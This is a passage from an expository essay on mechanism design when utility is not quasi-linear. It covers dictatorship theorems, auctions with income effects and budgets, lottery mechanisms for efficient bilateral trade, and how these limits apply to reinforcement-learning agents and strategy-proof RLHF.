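| 0, 5, 5 | 5, 0, 0 | 5, 6, 0 | $b$ |
| 0, 6, 9 | 9, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | $a$ |

Agent 2's charges depend only on agent 1's report, so they are the same in both rows. When agent 2 values $b$ at 5, it gets $b$, so $b$ can cost it at most 5 more than $a$; otherwise it would lie to get $a$. When agent 2 values $b$ at 6, it gets $a$, so $b$ must cost it at least 6 more than $a$; otherwise it would lie to get $b$. No charges satisfy both conditions.

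The difference between agent 2's charges for $b$ and $a$ must match the extra amount agent 1 would pay for $a$. But that amount changes with agent 1's charge for $b$, which agent 2 can alter through its own report. Ma and colleagues' proof covers any weights and bonuses and any type that is not parallel, so only one agent can have a positive weight. They then show that this agent must be a fixed-price dictator even when several agents have types that are not parallel.

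If the designer is certain that at least two agents have parallel types, the result no longer holds. The designer can then divide all the weight between those two and ignore everyone else's preferences.

Requiring Pareto efficiency makes dictatorship unavoidable even if only one agent might have a type that is not parallel. The dictator also pays nothing, because an efficient mechanism cannot set prices that steer the dictator away from its favourite option.

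### Flat fees and two slopes

This result is so strong partly because it requires that no agent loses by taking part and that the mechanism never pays anyone. Without these requirements, a designer can sometimes avoid the problem with a flat fee. Suppose agent 1's type violates the parallel condition only when its payments are below 1. The mechanism can charge agent 1 a fee of 1 whatever happens, then run generalised VCG on any further payments. This mechanism is strategy-proof and shares power between the agents, but agent 1 may pay 1 for its least favourite decision. If the violation occurs only when the agent is close to its worst outcome, a flat bonus can have the same effect.

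No flat fee works for the type in the opening example, because the extra amount that agent 1 would pay for $a$ changes at every level of payment. Ma and colleagues generalise this example to a linear domain with two slopes. Each agent's utility falls linearly with its payment at one of two rates, and the rate can differ between decisions. Values can be any numbers, and any combination of the two rates is possible. With at least three decisions, every strategy-proof mechanism that can pick each decision and uses no lotteries is a fixed-price dictatorship. This holds even if the mechanism can leave agents worse off for taking part or pay them money.

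In this case the usual arguments determine the differences between an agent's charges but not their overall level. If all of agent 1's charges rise by 1, its utility falls by 2 under $b$ but only by 1 under $a$, so it may switch from $b$ to $a$. Ma and colleagues use such switches to show that agent 1's charges must stay the same whenever agent 2 changes its report without changing how much more it would pay for one decision than for another. With three decisions, a few such changes can turn any report into any other. Agent 1's charges therefore cannot depend on agent 2's report, which is possible only if agent 2 has no weight.

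The theorem holds however close the two rates are, even if the designer knows them. But it concerns only whether an agent can ever gain by lying, not how much. If agent 1's utility under $b$ were $6 - 1.001z$ instead of $6 - 2z$, the VCG mechanism would still not be strategy-proof, but agent 1 could gain at most 0.006 by lying. A designer who can tolerate such small incentives to lie loses little by keeping VCG when utility is nearly quasi-linear.

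### Selling a single object

Strategy-proofness is easier to achieve when a mechanism allocates private objects, because each agent cares only about what it receives and pays. In Vickrey's second-price auction for a single object, a bidder's own bid affects only whether it wins, not the price it pays if it does. The bidder wants to win exactly when that price is below the most it would pay, however its utility depends on money, so bidding that maximum is still its best strategy.

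The auction is also efficient, but only in the Pareto sense. Without quasi-linear utility, the total value of a decision is no longer well defined, since what an agent will pay depends on what it has already paid. Pareto efficiency here takes account of the seller's revenue as well as the bidders' preferences. (A seller with a private value for the object would bring back the problems of two-person trade.)

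Malik and Mishra (2020), in *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions*, explain why the Vickrey auction meets this standard. If the bids are 10 and 7, the first bidder wins and pays 7. Any improvement would have to give the object to someone else or change what the winner pays. The second bidder will not pay more than 7 for the object, and the first will not pay anything without it. Revenue therefore cannot exceed 7 without making a bidder worse off, and it would be lower if either bidder gained.

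This also changes how we should judge the earlier case, in which a bidder who valued an item at 10 but had only 6 in cash lost to a rival who valued it at 7. The outcome is Pareto efficient, because the poorer bidder could not afford to buy the item from the winner.

Saitoh and Serizawa proved in 2008 that this auction extends to several identical objects when each buyer wants only one. If there are more buyers than objects and preferences may take any ordinary form, it is the only mechanism that is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational and never pays a buyer.

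### Different objects, one for each buyer

The opening example can also describe the sale of two objects, A and B, to two buyers who each want at most one. Under $a$, agent 1 gets A. Under $b$, agent 1 gets B and agent 2 gets A. Under $c$, agent 1 gets nothing and agent 2 gets A. Agent 2 wants only A and values it at 5.

VCG still fails here, but another mechanism works. It sets a price for each object so that every buyer can have the option it likes best at those prices and any unsold object is free. Gabrielle Demange and David Gale showed in 1985 that one such list of prices always has the lowest price for every object, and that a mechanism using this list is strategy-proof.

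In the example, both buyers prefer A to a free B if A costs less than 4. At a price of 4, agent 1 is equally happy with B, so agent 2 buys A and gains 1. Agent 1 gets B and a utility of 6, the most it could have obtained by lying under VCG. This outcome is also efficient, unlike the VCG outcome. VCG sells A to agent 1 for 5, but the seller could sell A to agent 2 for 5 and B to agent 1 for 0.5, which would leave both buyers exactly as well off and bring in more money.

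The argument for dictatorship does not apply here because agent 2 gets A under both $b$ and $c$, so it must value them equally. In the second row of the table, agent 2 valued $c$ more than $b$, which raised agent 1's charge for $b$ from 0 to 3. When the two buyers compete for A, agent 1's charge for B is always 0, so the extra amount agent 1 would pay for A is always 4.

Morimoto and Serizawa (2015), in *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences*, proved that this minimum-price rule is the only one that is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational and never pays a buyer who gets nothing. Their proof assumes that there are more buyers than objects. Sakai and Serizawa (2021) extended the result to any number of buyers and objects, for rules that never pay any buyer.

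The simultaneous ascending auction, which many governments use, leads to the same outcome if the bidders are honest. All the prices start at zero, and the auctioneer raises the price of any group of objects that too many bidders want. In the example, the price of A rises until agent 1 is willing to switch to B. Morimoto and Serizawa argue that quasi-linear utility is a poor assumption for spectrum auctions because a licence often costs at least as much as the bidder earns in a year. A bidder may have to take out expensive loans or have too little money left to build a network.

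*Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2026) drops the efficiency requirement. The mechanism must instead sell every object and leave any two buyers with identical preferences equally well off. As usual, it must also be strategy-proof and individually rational and never pay anyone. When there are more buyers than objects, the minimum-price rule is again the only mechanism that qualifies, so fair treatment, combined with the other conditions, leads to efficiency.

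Under quasi-linear utility, many other mechanisms also meet these conditions. A mechanism has to work for every type that may occur, so allowing more types leaves fewer mechanisms. The theorem also needs the fairness condition. Without it, the designer could let one favoured buyer take any object for free and then use the minimum-price rule for everyone else.

The restriction to one object each is realistic in some markets. Kazumura and colleagues mention housing, sports franchises and the first British spectrum auction, which allowed each bidder to win only one licence.

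### Buyers who want several objects

The minimum-price rule no longer works if even one buyer might want more than one object. Kazumura and Serizawa (2015), in *Efficiency and strategy-proofness in object assignment problems with multi demand preferences*, consider a domain containing all preferences under which a buyer wants only one object, plus a single preference under which a second object is always worth having. With more buyers than objects, no mechanism on this domain is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational without paying buyers who get nothing. The added preference can be quasi-linear, so the impossibility comes from combining income effects in some buyers with demand for several objects in others.

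An example from Malik and Mishra illustrates the conflict. Buyer 1 has quasi-linear utility and wants only the pair of objects A and B, for which it would pay up to 5. Buyers 2 and 3 want one object each and would pay up to 3 for A or 4 for B, so they are indifferent between A at 3 and B at 4. The less they pay, the more they would add to get B instead of A, so they prefer B at 2 to A at 1.

If VCG treats these amounts as values, buyers 2 and 3 get one object each. Suppose buyer 2 gets A. The other buyers' total value would be 5 without buyer 2 and is 4 with it, so buyer 2 pays 1. If buyer 2 instead claims that it has no use for A, it gets B, buyer 3 gets A, and buyer 2 pays 5 − 3 = 2. Buyer 2 prefers B at 2 to A at 1, so it gains by lying. A quasi-linear buyer would be indifferent between the two. Malik and Mishra prove that any mechanism with all the desired properties would have to produce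 the VCG outcomes in such cases, so none can avoid the problem.

Baisa (2020) found a similar conflict for identical units when buyers want several. Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa (2026) show that, when the set of possible preferences is varied enough, the conflict arises if the set includes even one preference in which each extra unit is worth less than the last and greater wealth raises or lowers what the buyer will pay. Vickrey's efficient auction for several units therefore depends on quasi-linear utility.

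Market-clearing prices may also fail to exist when buyers want several objects. *The Equilibrium Existence Duality* (Baldwin, Edhan and colleagues, 2020) shows that whether these prices exist depends on how buyers substitute one object for another as prices change, not on income effects.

One compromise is to sell the objects in bundles that the designer chooses beforehand. Each buyer can win at most one bundle, and the minimum-price rule sets the prices. Kazumura and colleagues report a 2025 result by Shinozaki and Serizawa that this is the only kind of mechanism that is strategy-proof, treats identical buyers equally, never pays anyone and satisfies a weaker version of efficiency. But buyers may value the objects most in combinations that the designer did not anticipate.

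### Budget limits

A similar problem arises when a buyer's utility is quasi-linear only until its money runs out. Suppose a buyer values each of two identical units at 10 but has only 12 in cash, and a rival with plenty of cash values each unit at 5. The first buyer would pay at most 10 for one unit and 12 for both. If VCG treats these amounts as values, it gives each buyer one unit and charges the first buyer 5. By claiming that it would pay 16 for both units, the first buyer could get them at the VCG price of 10, which it can afford, and raise its gain from 5 to 10. The outcome under truthful reports is also inefficient, because the first buyer has 7 left and could buy the rival's unit for more than the 5 it is worth to the rival.

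This buyer violates the parallel condition because the amount they would pay for a second unit depends on the price of the first. It is 10 if the first is free and 2 if the first costs 10.

Shahar Dobzinski, Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan proved in 2012 that if budgets are private, no auction of several units can always be strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational without using lotteries or paying bidders. Lawrence Ausubel's ascending auction meets all these conditions if the seller knows the budgets and each bidder values all units equally. But Malik and Mishra cite a 2012 proof by Lavi and May that no auction can always meet them if bidders may value a second unit differently from the first, even with two bidders, two units and known but unequal budgets.

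The failures can be rare. Malik and Mishra also cite Le (2018), who finds that a modified VCG mechanism has all the desired properties for almost every combination of preferences when each bidder wants one particular bundle and has a limited budget.

### When wealth makes buyers keener

Malik and Mishra's main result is that efficiency can survive in a case where buyers want several objects and have income effects. Each buyer sorts bundles into acceptable and unacceptable ones and is indifferent between the acceptable ones. A data company, for example, may need any set of network links that connects two cities. Such a buyer cares only about whether it wins an acceptable bundle and what it pays, much like a bidder for a single object. Generalised VCG is therefore strategy-proof for these buyers, whatever their income effects.

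Whether the mechanism is also efficient depends on the direction of the income effects. Suppose buyer 1 has quasi-linear utility and would pay 3.9 for a pair of objects, while buyers 2 and 3 each need one object and would each pay up to 2 for it. Buyers 2 and 3 win, and each pays 3.9 − 2 = 1.9, so the seller receives 3.8.

Now suppose buyers 2 and 3 are unusual in that they will pay less for an object the richer they are. In Malik and Mishra's example, each of them is as happy with an object at a price of 1.9 as with no object and a gift of 0.025. The seller could take both objects back, give each of these buyers 0.025 and sell the pair to buyer 1 for 3.9. Nobody would be worse off, and the seller would have 3.85 instead of 3.8, so the VCG outcome is inefficient. The remaining conditions allow no other outcome. Malik and Mishra therefore conclude that no mechanism works if buyers may have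 any preferences of this all-or-nothing kind and there are at least three buyers and two objects.

With most goods, people are willing to pay more when they are richer. Winning an object for less than it is worth to a buyer makes the buyer effectively richer, so a winner would want more than 0.1 to give the object up. The seller would have to pay out more than 0.2 in total, leaving less than 3.7. Malik and Mishra prove that generalised VCG is always efficient when all buyers have all-or-nothing preferences and income effects in this direction. If buyers may also have any quasi-linear all-or-nothing preference, it is the only mechanism that is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and never pays anyone.

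The result is fragile, because VCG was not strategy-proof for the buyers in the earlier example who wanted either A or B, even though they also became keener as they paid less. A designer can sell efficiently with the minimum-price rule if every buyer wants only one object, or with generalised VCG if every buyer has all-or-nothing preferences and the usual income effects. But Malik and Mishra show that no mechanism has all the desired properties if buyers of either kind may take part.

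## Can risk aversion and wealth effects make efficient trade possible?

Dropping the assumption of quasi-linear utility can make efficient trade between a buyer and a seller possible, although in most of the cases so far it limited what a designer could achieve. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem relies on this assumption. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, showed that without it some mechanisms that use lotteries are efficient, balance their payments and keep both traders willing to take part.

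### One draw for the good and the money

In Garratt and Pycia's example, a trader's utility is $(1+\theta x)m$, where $m$ is the trader's money, $x$ is 1 if the trader has the good and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the trader's private type, between 0 and 1. An extra unit of money therefore raises utility by 1 for a trader without the good and by $1+\theta$ for a trader who has it.

Suppose that each trader has one unit of money, the seller's type is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.8. Without trade, their utilities are 1.5 and 1. No ordinary sale can benefit both traders, because the seller needs a price of at least 0.5 to keep her utility at 1.5, while the buyer will pay at most 0.44, since paying $p$ leaves him with utility $1.8(1-p)$.

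Garratt and Pycia's mechanism instead holds a single draw for the good and all the money. Each trader wins with probability equal to their share of the money, here one half. The seller's expected utility is $\tfrac12 \times 1.5 \times 2 = 1.5$, the same as before, and the buyer's rises from 1 to $\tfrac12 \times 1.8 \times 2 = 1.8$. In general, a seller of type $c$ with money $m_s$ keeps her utility of $(1+c)m_s$, and a buyer of type $v$ with money $m_b$ goes from $m_b$ to $(1+v)m_b$. The draw doesn't depend on the traders' types, so the mechanism is strategy-proof and works for any distribution of types.

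We can show that the draw is efficient by dividing the seller's utility by 1.5 and the buyer's by 1.8, then adding the results. A unit of money adds 1 to this sum if it belongs to the trader with the good, and less than 1 otherwise. There are two units, so the sum cannot exceed 2 under any division of the good and the money, or any lottery over such divisions. The draw makes the sum exactly 2. An outcome that was better for one trader and no worse for the other would raise the sum above 2, so no such outcome exists. The same argument works for every pair of types.

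An outcome can now be efficient even if the good goes to the person who values it less. If the seller's type were 0.9 and the buyer's 0.1, the buyer would still win half the time. The seller would then want the good back but have no money to buy it, so no further trade could benefit both.

### Where the extra gains come from

With quasi-linear utility, trade creates a gain only by moving the good to the person who values it more. In the example, money is also worth more to the trader who has the good, so moving money to that trader creates a second gain.

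The traders can share this gain through a small lottery. Suppose the buyer gets the good with probability 1%, and pays the seller only if she keeps it. Giving up a 1% chance of the good lowers her utility by 0.005. Since money is worth 1.5 a unit to her when she keeps the good, a payment of 0.0034 compensates her. The buyer gains 0.008 from his 1% chance and would pay up to 0.0081 for it. They can therefore agree on a lottery, although they could not agree on a sale. They could agree on one even if both had type 0.5, when there would be no gain from trade in a quasi-linear model.

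Such gains arise when the good is normal, meaning that a person will pay more for it when richer. In the example, a buyer of type 0.8 will pay up to 44% of his money, however much he has.

Risk aversion about money has a similar effect. Suppose both traders have utility $\theta x + \log m$, with the same $\theta$. The seller has the good and \$100,000, the buyer has \$110,000, and $\theta$ is such that a sale at \$10,000 would leave both as well off as before. Each trader is then indifferent between having the good with \$100,000 and having \$110,000 without it, so an even chance of each would be worth the same. Now suppose the buyer instead pays \$5,000 for certain and a coin toss decides who gets the good. Each trader still has an even chance of getting the good, but has \$105,000 for certain instead of an even chance of \$100,000 or \$110,000, which a risk-averse person prefers.

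The table shows the monetary value of this gain for goods at different prices. The seller always has \$100,000, the buyer has \$100,000 plus the price, and the buyer pays half the price before the coin toss.

| Price at which a sale changes nothing | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total gain as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$100 | \$0.01 | \$0.01 | 0.03% |
| \$10,000 | \$114 | \$125 | 2.4% |
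| \$100,000 | \$6,066 | \$12,132 | 18% |

For goods that cost little compared with the traders' wealth, the gain grows roughly with the square of the price, so it is negligible for everyday purchases but substantial for a house or a family business.

### The general theorem

The extra gains do not guarantee that efficient trade is possible, because the traders also need information rents, and the mechanism must now induce honest reports about a more complicated decision. With quasi-linear utility, efficiency determines who gets the good, and the designer uses money to reward honesty. Garratt and Pycia reverse these roles, using efficiency to determine the payments and the allocation of the good to reward honesty.

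For any pair of types, a range of lotteries between two allocations is efficient. In one allocation, the seller has the good and a certain amount of money, and in the other, the buyer has the good and a certain amount of money. Efficiency determines these amounts but not the probability of each allocation, so the designer can vary the probability to reward honesty.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

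- Utility rises with money and with having the good, and traders are strictly risk-averse about money.
- The good is normal.
- A higher type raises the value of the good by a larger proportion than it raises the value of an extra unit of money, and the second proportion is the same however much money the trader has. Any utility of the form $\theta x + V(m)$ meets this condition.
- The traders' utilities do not depend much on their types, or their types lie in narrow enough intervals.

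Under these conditions, for every initial division of the money except possibly one, some mechanism is efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible, interim individually rational and balanced. The distribution of types can be anything, and the types may be correlated. (The first example falls just outside the theorem, because its utility is linear in money.)

The last assumption is the most restrictive, but it would not help with quasi-linear utility. If both traders' values are uniform on the same interval, the subsidy needed for efficient trade equals the whole gain from trade, however narrow the interval. With a normal good, narrowing the intervals shrinks the rents while the gain from the lottery remains, so the gain eventually covers them.

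The proof has three cases, depending on how much money the seller starts with. If she is rich enough, it is efficient for her to keep the good whatever the types are. If she is poor enough, a sale on fixed terms is efficient for all types. These two cases are easy because the traders' wealth already determines who should have the good, much as efficient trade is easy when the buyer's value is certain to exceed the seller's.

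The third case, between these two, needs a lottery. Let $\pi(c,v)$ be the probability that the seller gets the good when the reports are $c$ and $v$. Let $m^S$ and $m^B$ be the amounts of money that the seller and the buyer have when they get it, and let $M$ be the total. A seller of type $c$ who reports $\hat c$ expects a utility of

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\pi(\hat c,v)\,u\big(1,m^S(\hat c,v),c\big) + \big(1-\pi(\hat c,v)\big)\,u\big(0,M-m^B(\hat c,v),c\big)\Big] ,$$

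and $\pi$ must make $\hat c = c$ her best report. This gives an equation for how $\pi$ changes with $c$, and the buyer's incentives give another for how it changes with $v$. Each equation has to hold only on average over the other trader's types. Garratt and Pycia prove that a solution always exists, whatever probability they start from at one chosen pair of types. If the intervals are narrow, $\pi$ is nearly constant, so it stays between 0 and 1 and both traders still gain. The assumption about how types affect utility then ensures that the honest report is a best report and not a worst one.

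### A wide range of types

The theorem covers only limited private information, but Garratt and Pycia give an example with a lot of it. Utility is $\theta x + \log m$, both types are uniform between 2 and 100, and the traders have one unit of money between them. The seller gets a share $v/(c+v)$ of the money whoever gets the good, so a trader who claims to value the good more gets less money.

Garratt and Pycia calculate that a seller of type 51 would lose by reporting 2. Against a buyer of type 51, her share of the money would rise from 50% to 96%. But her average chance of getting the good would fall from 50.5% to 43.3%, and her expected utility from 24.87 to 22.01. Even the most reluctant traders, a seller of type 100 and a buyer of type 2, expect to gain 0.79 by taking part.

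However, the initial division of money in this example is extreme. The seller starts with less than one part in $10^{22}$ of the money, and even a buyer of the lowest type would give up 86% of his money for the good. The example proves that wide differences in private information are not always an obstacle, but we can learn little from it about ordinary sales.

### Measured risk aversion

Garratt and Pycia (2023) address this gap in a discussion paper with the same title. The 2015 version relies mainly on private information having a limited effect on utility. The 2023 version adds that efficient trade is possible if risk aversion or wealth effects are large enough. It also reports that under empirically grounded assumptions about risk aversion and the elasticity of trade, two parties can trade efficiently despite substantial differences in what they know. If this is right, the impossibility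 result may not apply to some real negotiations.

No journal has published the full paper. It is still listed as a working paper on Pycia's publications page, which includes work from 2026, and the only publication listed for it is a one-paragraph abstract in conference proceedings.

The stakes probably matter as much as the degree of risk aversion. The logarithmic utility in the table has a relative risk aversion of 1, and for small stakes the gains grow roughly in proportion to risk aversion. Even with a relative risk aversion of 5, the two traders would together gain only about 12 cents on a \$100 item. For a good worth \$10,000, the total gain in the table is \$239. With quasi-linear utility and uniform values, \$239 would cover the subsidy for efficient trade only if each trader's value ranged over no more than about \$1,400. This is a rough guide, since wealth effects also change which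 decisions are efficient, but it suggests that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem remains a good approximation for goods that are cheap relative to the traders' wealth.

Garratt and Pycia acknowledge that the scope for efficient trade shrinks as utility approaches the quasi-linear form, but point out that efficient trade is possible in cases arbitrarily close to it. Both can be true because efficient trade requires narrower intervals of types as utility gets closer to quasi-linear.

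### Carrying out the lottery

In the first example, the seller loses both the good and all her money half the time. The outcome is efficient, so the traders could not agree to change it afterwards, but the loser would still have a strong reason to refuse to pay. The mechanism therefore needs a draw that both sides trust and a court that will enforce the result. The traders risk less when utility has the form $\theta x + V(m)$, because each trader's money is then the same whoever wins, and only the good depends on chance.

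The designer must also know how much money each trader has. Garratt and Pycia suggest that this may be easier to verify than preferences. In the first example, traders have no reason to understate their money. If the seller hid half of hers, her chance of winning would fall to one third and her expected utility from 1.5 to 1.33. If the buyer hid half of his, his expected utility would fall from 1.8 to 1.53. Overstating would raise a trader's chance of winning, so the mechanism needs a large enough penalty for a loser who cannot hand over the amount reported.

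Some lotteries of this kind might also help with collective decisions. Garratt and Pycia mention two agents who disagree about whether to provide a public good. An efficient mechanism may exist if each agent values money more when the decision is the one that agent prefers.

### Dependence on beliefs

The general mechanism, unlike the draw in the first example, is only Bayesian incentive compatible, so it needs shared beliefs, as the expected-externality mechanism does. Garratt and Pycia also prove that this is usually unavoidable. If efficiency requires a lottery and both traders would have some money whoever won it, for all but exceptional utility functions no efficient mechanism makes honesty best for each trader whatever the other's type.

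The reason is that the two equations for $\pi$ can conflict. If honesty must be best for the seller against every type of buyer, her equation must hold for each $v$ separately, which determines how $\pi$ changes with $c$ at every point. The buyer's equation likewise determines how $\pi$ changes with $v$. Changing $c$ and then $v$ must therefore lead to the same probability as changing $v$ and then $c$, but for most utility functions it does not. When the equations have to hold only on average, there is enough freedom to avoid the conflict.

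With income effects, Vickrey's auction remains Pareto efficient if outcomes cannot include lotteries. If they can, a lottery may be better for both the bidders and the seller. Garratt and Pycia cite a 2013 example by Brian Baisa in which a seller without private information offers a normal good, and no strategy-proof mechanism with voluntary participation and no subsidy is efficient.

Risk aversion can still help when a mechanism must work for all beliefs. *Ex-post constrained-efficient bilateral trade with risk-averse traders* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2008) studies mechanisms in which honesty is each trader's best choice and participation is worthwhile for every pair of types. With risk-neutral traders, the best such mechanisms are again lotteries over posted prices. With risk-averse traders, a mechanism can do better if the reports set a single price and the probability of trading at it. A buyer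 who understates his value then gets a lower price but a smaller chance of trading. The more risk-averse he is, the smaller the drop in probability needed to keep him honest, so fewer worthwhile trades are lost. These mechanisms generally approach full efficiency only as risk aversion grows without limit. Chatterjee and Samuelson found the same limit for sealed bids in 1983.

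## Do the limits apply to artificial agents with reward functions?

The theorems apply to any agent, human or not, that has private information and acts to raise its own utility. AI researchers have applied both the mechanisms and the impossibility results to software agents. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent learns to choose the actions that bring it the highest total reward. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. A mechanism designer must take people's attitudes to money as given, but a developer chooses an artificial agent's reward function and can therefore make its utility quasi-linear.

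### Reward functions as types

*Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (Curry, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that makes a series of decisions affecting several agents. Each agent's type is its reward function, so telling the truth means reporting that function. The system uses the reports to choose a policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) and charges each agent a payment.

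Suppose a machine can run one job a day and two agents each have one job. Their rewards depend on the day.

| | Job runs on day 1 | Job runs on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 4 |

The VCG mechanism runs agent 1's job first, for a total reward of 10 instead of 7. Agent 2 would have gone first if agent 1 were absent, so agent 1 pays the 1 that agent 2 loses by waiting. Agent 2 pays nothing. If agent 2 claimed a reward of 9 for day 1, its job would run first, but it would pay the 4 that agent 1 loses by waiting and end up with a net reward of 1 instead of 4.

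Affine maximisers carry over in the same way. The system chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_i w_i\, r_i(s_t,a_t) + b(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big] ,$$

where $r_i(s_t,a_t)$ is agent $i$'s reward for action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $b$ is a bonus that the designer attaches to actions. With only one situation, this is ordinary mechanism design, so artificial agents do not escape Roberts' theorem.

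Curry and colleagues use this to search for good mechanisms by computer. Every choice of weights and bonuses gives a strategy-proof mechanism, so they can optimize for other goals, such as revenue, without giving agents a reason to lie. In tests on sequential auctions, task scheduling and navigation, the mechanisms they found did better than VCG.

### When a payment counts as reward

Curry and colleagues state the quasi-linear assumption openly, by treating a payment as negative reward. Agent $i$ then maximises

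$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] - p_i .$$

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, pairs the VCG payment with the counterfactual baseline already used in reinforcement learning. Researchers subtract this baseline from an agent's reward so that the agent gets credit only for its own contribution.

The formula holds only if a payment lowers the agent's total reward at a fixed rate. If agents pay in computing credits that they also need for their work, a credit is worth more to an agent that has few left. This is an income effect, and the results on budget limits apply. The rate is not fixed either if training treats any reward below −1 as −1, because a payment of 5 then deters an agent no more than a payment of 1. An agent that discounts future rewards will also discount a late payment, so the designer has to scale it up. The agent's behaviour must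 also maximise the reward function it reports.

Even when the formula holds, the other limits remain. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) work through a sale between two agents under VCG and find that the mechanism has to subsidise it, as it does with human traders. A developer who runs both agents can avoid this by using their known reward functions and making them take part, so the limits matter when the agents have different owners.

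### Agents that plan and mechanisms that learn

Ng and colleagues study agents that act repeatedly in a shared environment. At each step, every agent reports a value for each possible joint action, and VCG selects the action and sets the payments. Each reported value has to include the agent's immediate reward plus its expected future rewards, minus its expected future payments.

This weakens the incentive guarantee, because an agent's best report now depends on how the others will behave in later steps. Ng and colleagues prove only that reporting honestly is best if the other agents are honest too.

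The agents must also agree on what a value includes. In one of Ng and colleagues' examples, only one agent can enter a tunnel to reach a treasure worth 100 to agent 1 and 90 to agent 2. If they report these values, agent 1 enters and pays 90. But if agent 1 subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, while agent 2 still reports 90, agent 2 gets the treasure for 10 despite valuing it less.

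Calculating the payments is harder when the system doesn't know the environment or the reward functions in advance. To charge an agent for the loss it causes, the system must know how well the others would have done without it, which it never observes. In *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022) solve this by having the system spend some early rounds exploring. The total loss from learning then grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, compared with $T^{1/2}$ for ordinary reinforcement learning. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $T^{1/2}$ is 1,000. Lyu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the $T^{2/3}$ rate. Telling the truth is also only approximately the best strategy for each agent, although the average gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

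### Without payments

Many systems cannot charge their users. Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, study a mechanism that works like a route-planning app. Agents report their types, the mechanism recommends a policy to each, and the agents then choose their own actions. An agent can lie about its type and ignore the recommendation, and doing both may benefit it when neither would alone. Guresti and colleagues say that without payments, a mechanism cannot always achieve the highest total reward while removing every incentive to lie or deviate.

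One approach trains a neural network to raise total reward and penalises it for any gain an agent could make by lying, deviating or staying out. In tests that included lane-changing and traffic congestion, total reward was close to that of agents trained purely to cooperate, and the incentives to cheat were much smaller.

The same problem arises when many people train a single model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers compare pairs of responses, and developers train a language model to produce the kind that labelers prefer. Labelers may have different aims. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) treat each labeler as an agent whose type is a reward function. They consider payments often impractical in this setting.

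Suppose labeler 1 cares only about detail and labeler 2 only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. A system that maximises total reward picks A, whose total is 1, over B, whose total is 0.75. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A's reported total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the system picks B. Her true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

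A single liar can do far more damage than this. In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one labeler claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. She lies because the response with that feature also benefits her slightly. The system picks that response, and the labelers' total reward falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero.

### The cost of honest feedback

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategy-proof method with $k$ labelers achieves at most $1/k$ of the highest possible total reward. With ten labelers the limit is 10%, and more data does not raise it.

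The proof turns the training problem into an election. Each of $k$ labelers gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer to a single question, almost 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategy-proof training method is then a strategy-proof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem either one labeler dictates the answer or only two answers can ever be chosen. A dictator's favourite may be nearly worthless to everyone else, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The total reward is then about 1 instead of about $k$. If only two answers can be chosen, both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

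Lotteries don't improve the bound, because the labelers may all have different favourites but the same second choice, like the 1,000 voters in an earlier example. A random dictator never picks that second choice.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. This would fail if, for example, more thorough answers were always longer. Their method estimates how much weight each labeler puts on each feature, then trains the model on the median weight for each feature. When the estimates are uncertain, it uses the least favourable plausible medians. The trained model raises a feature if its median weight is positive and lowers it if negative, so the labelers in effect decide each feature by majority vote. The method would be exactly strategy-proof if it had the true reported weights. Because it has to estimate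 them from comparisons, labelers can still gain a little by lying, but four times as many comparisons roughly halve the upper limit on that gain.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the method approaches the highest total reward as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, but this requires the median labeler to resemble the average one. If 90% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 10% give it a weight of 2, the average is 0.11 but the median is −0.1. The method then lowers the feature, although raising it would increase total reward, however many labelers there are.

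### Voting on two responses at a time

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds that more strategy-proof rules are possible in a model where each query has only two possible responses. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and adds up across queries, so the designer can settle each query by a separate vote. Each vote is strategy-proof, like a majority vote between two options, as long as extra support for a response never makes it less likely to be chosen. A vote on one query doesn't affect the others.

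One such rule is a random dictatorship, which answers each query as a randomly chosen person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single trained model can match its average effects, either exactly or as closely as desired, because a model can also choose its responses at random.

The loss can still be large. Suppose nine people prefer response A by 0.1 each and a tenth prefers B by 10. B is better by 9.1 in total, but a random dictatorship that gives each person an equal chance of deciding picks it only 10% of the time, less often than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorships cannot guarantee any fixed share of the highest possible total value.

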